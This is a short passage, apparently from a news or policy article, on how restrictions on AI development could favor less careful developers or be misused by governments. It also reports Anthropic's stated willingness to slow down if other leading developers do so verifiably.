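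Restrictions could also favor less careful developers. A lawsuit against one company leaves its rivals free to continue, even if they take fewer precautions. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a poorly designed power by slowing every company except one it favored. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. The company expects that it would slow down if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify, but the systems needed for verification don't exist yet.
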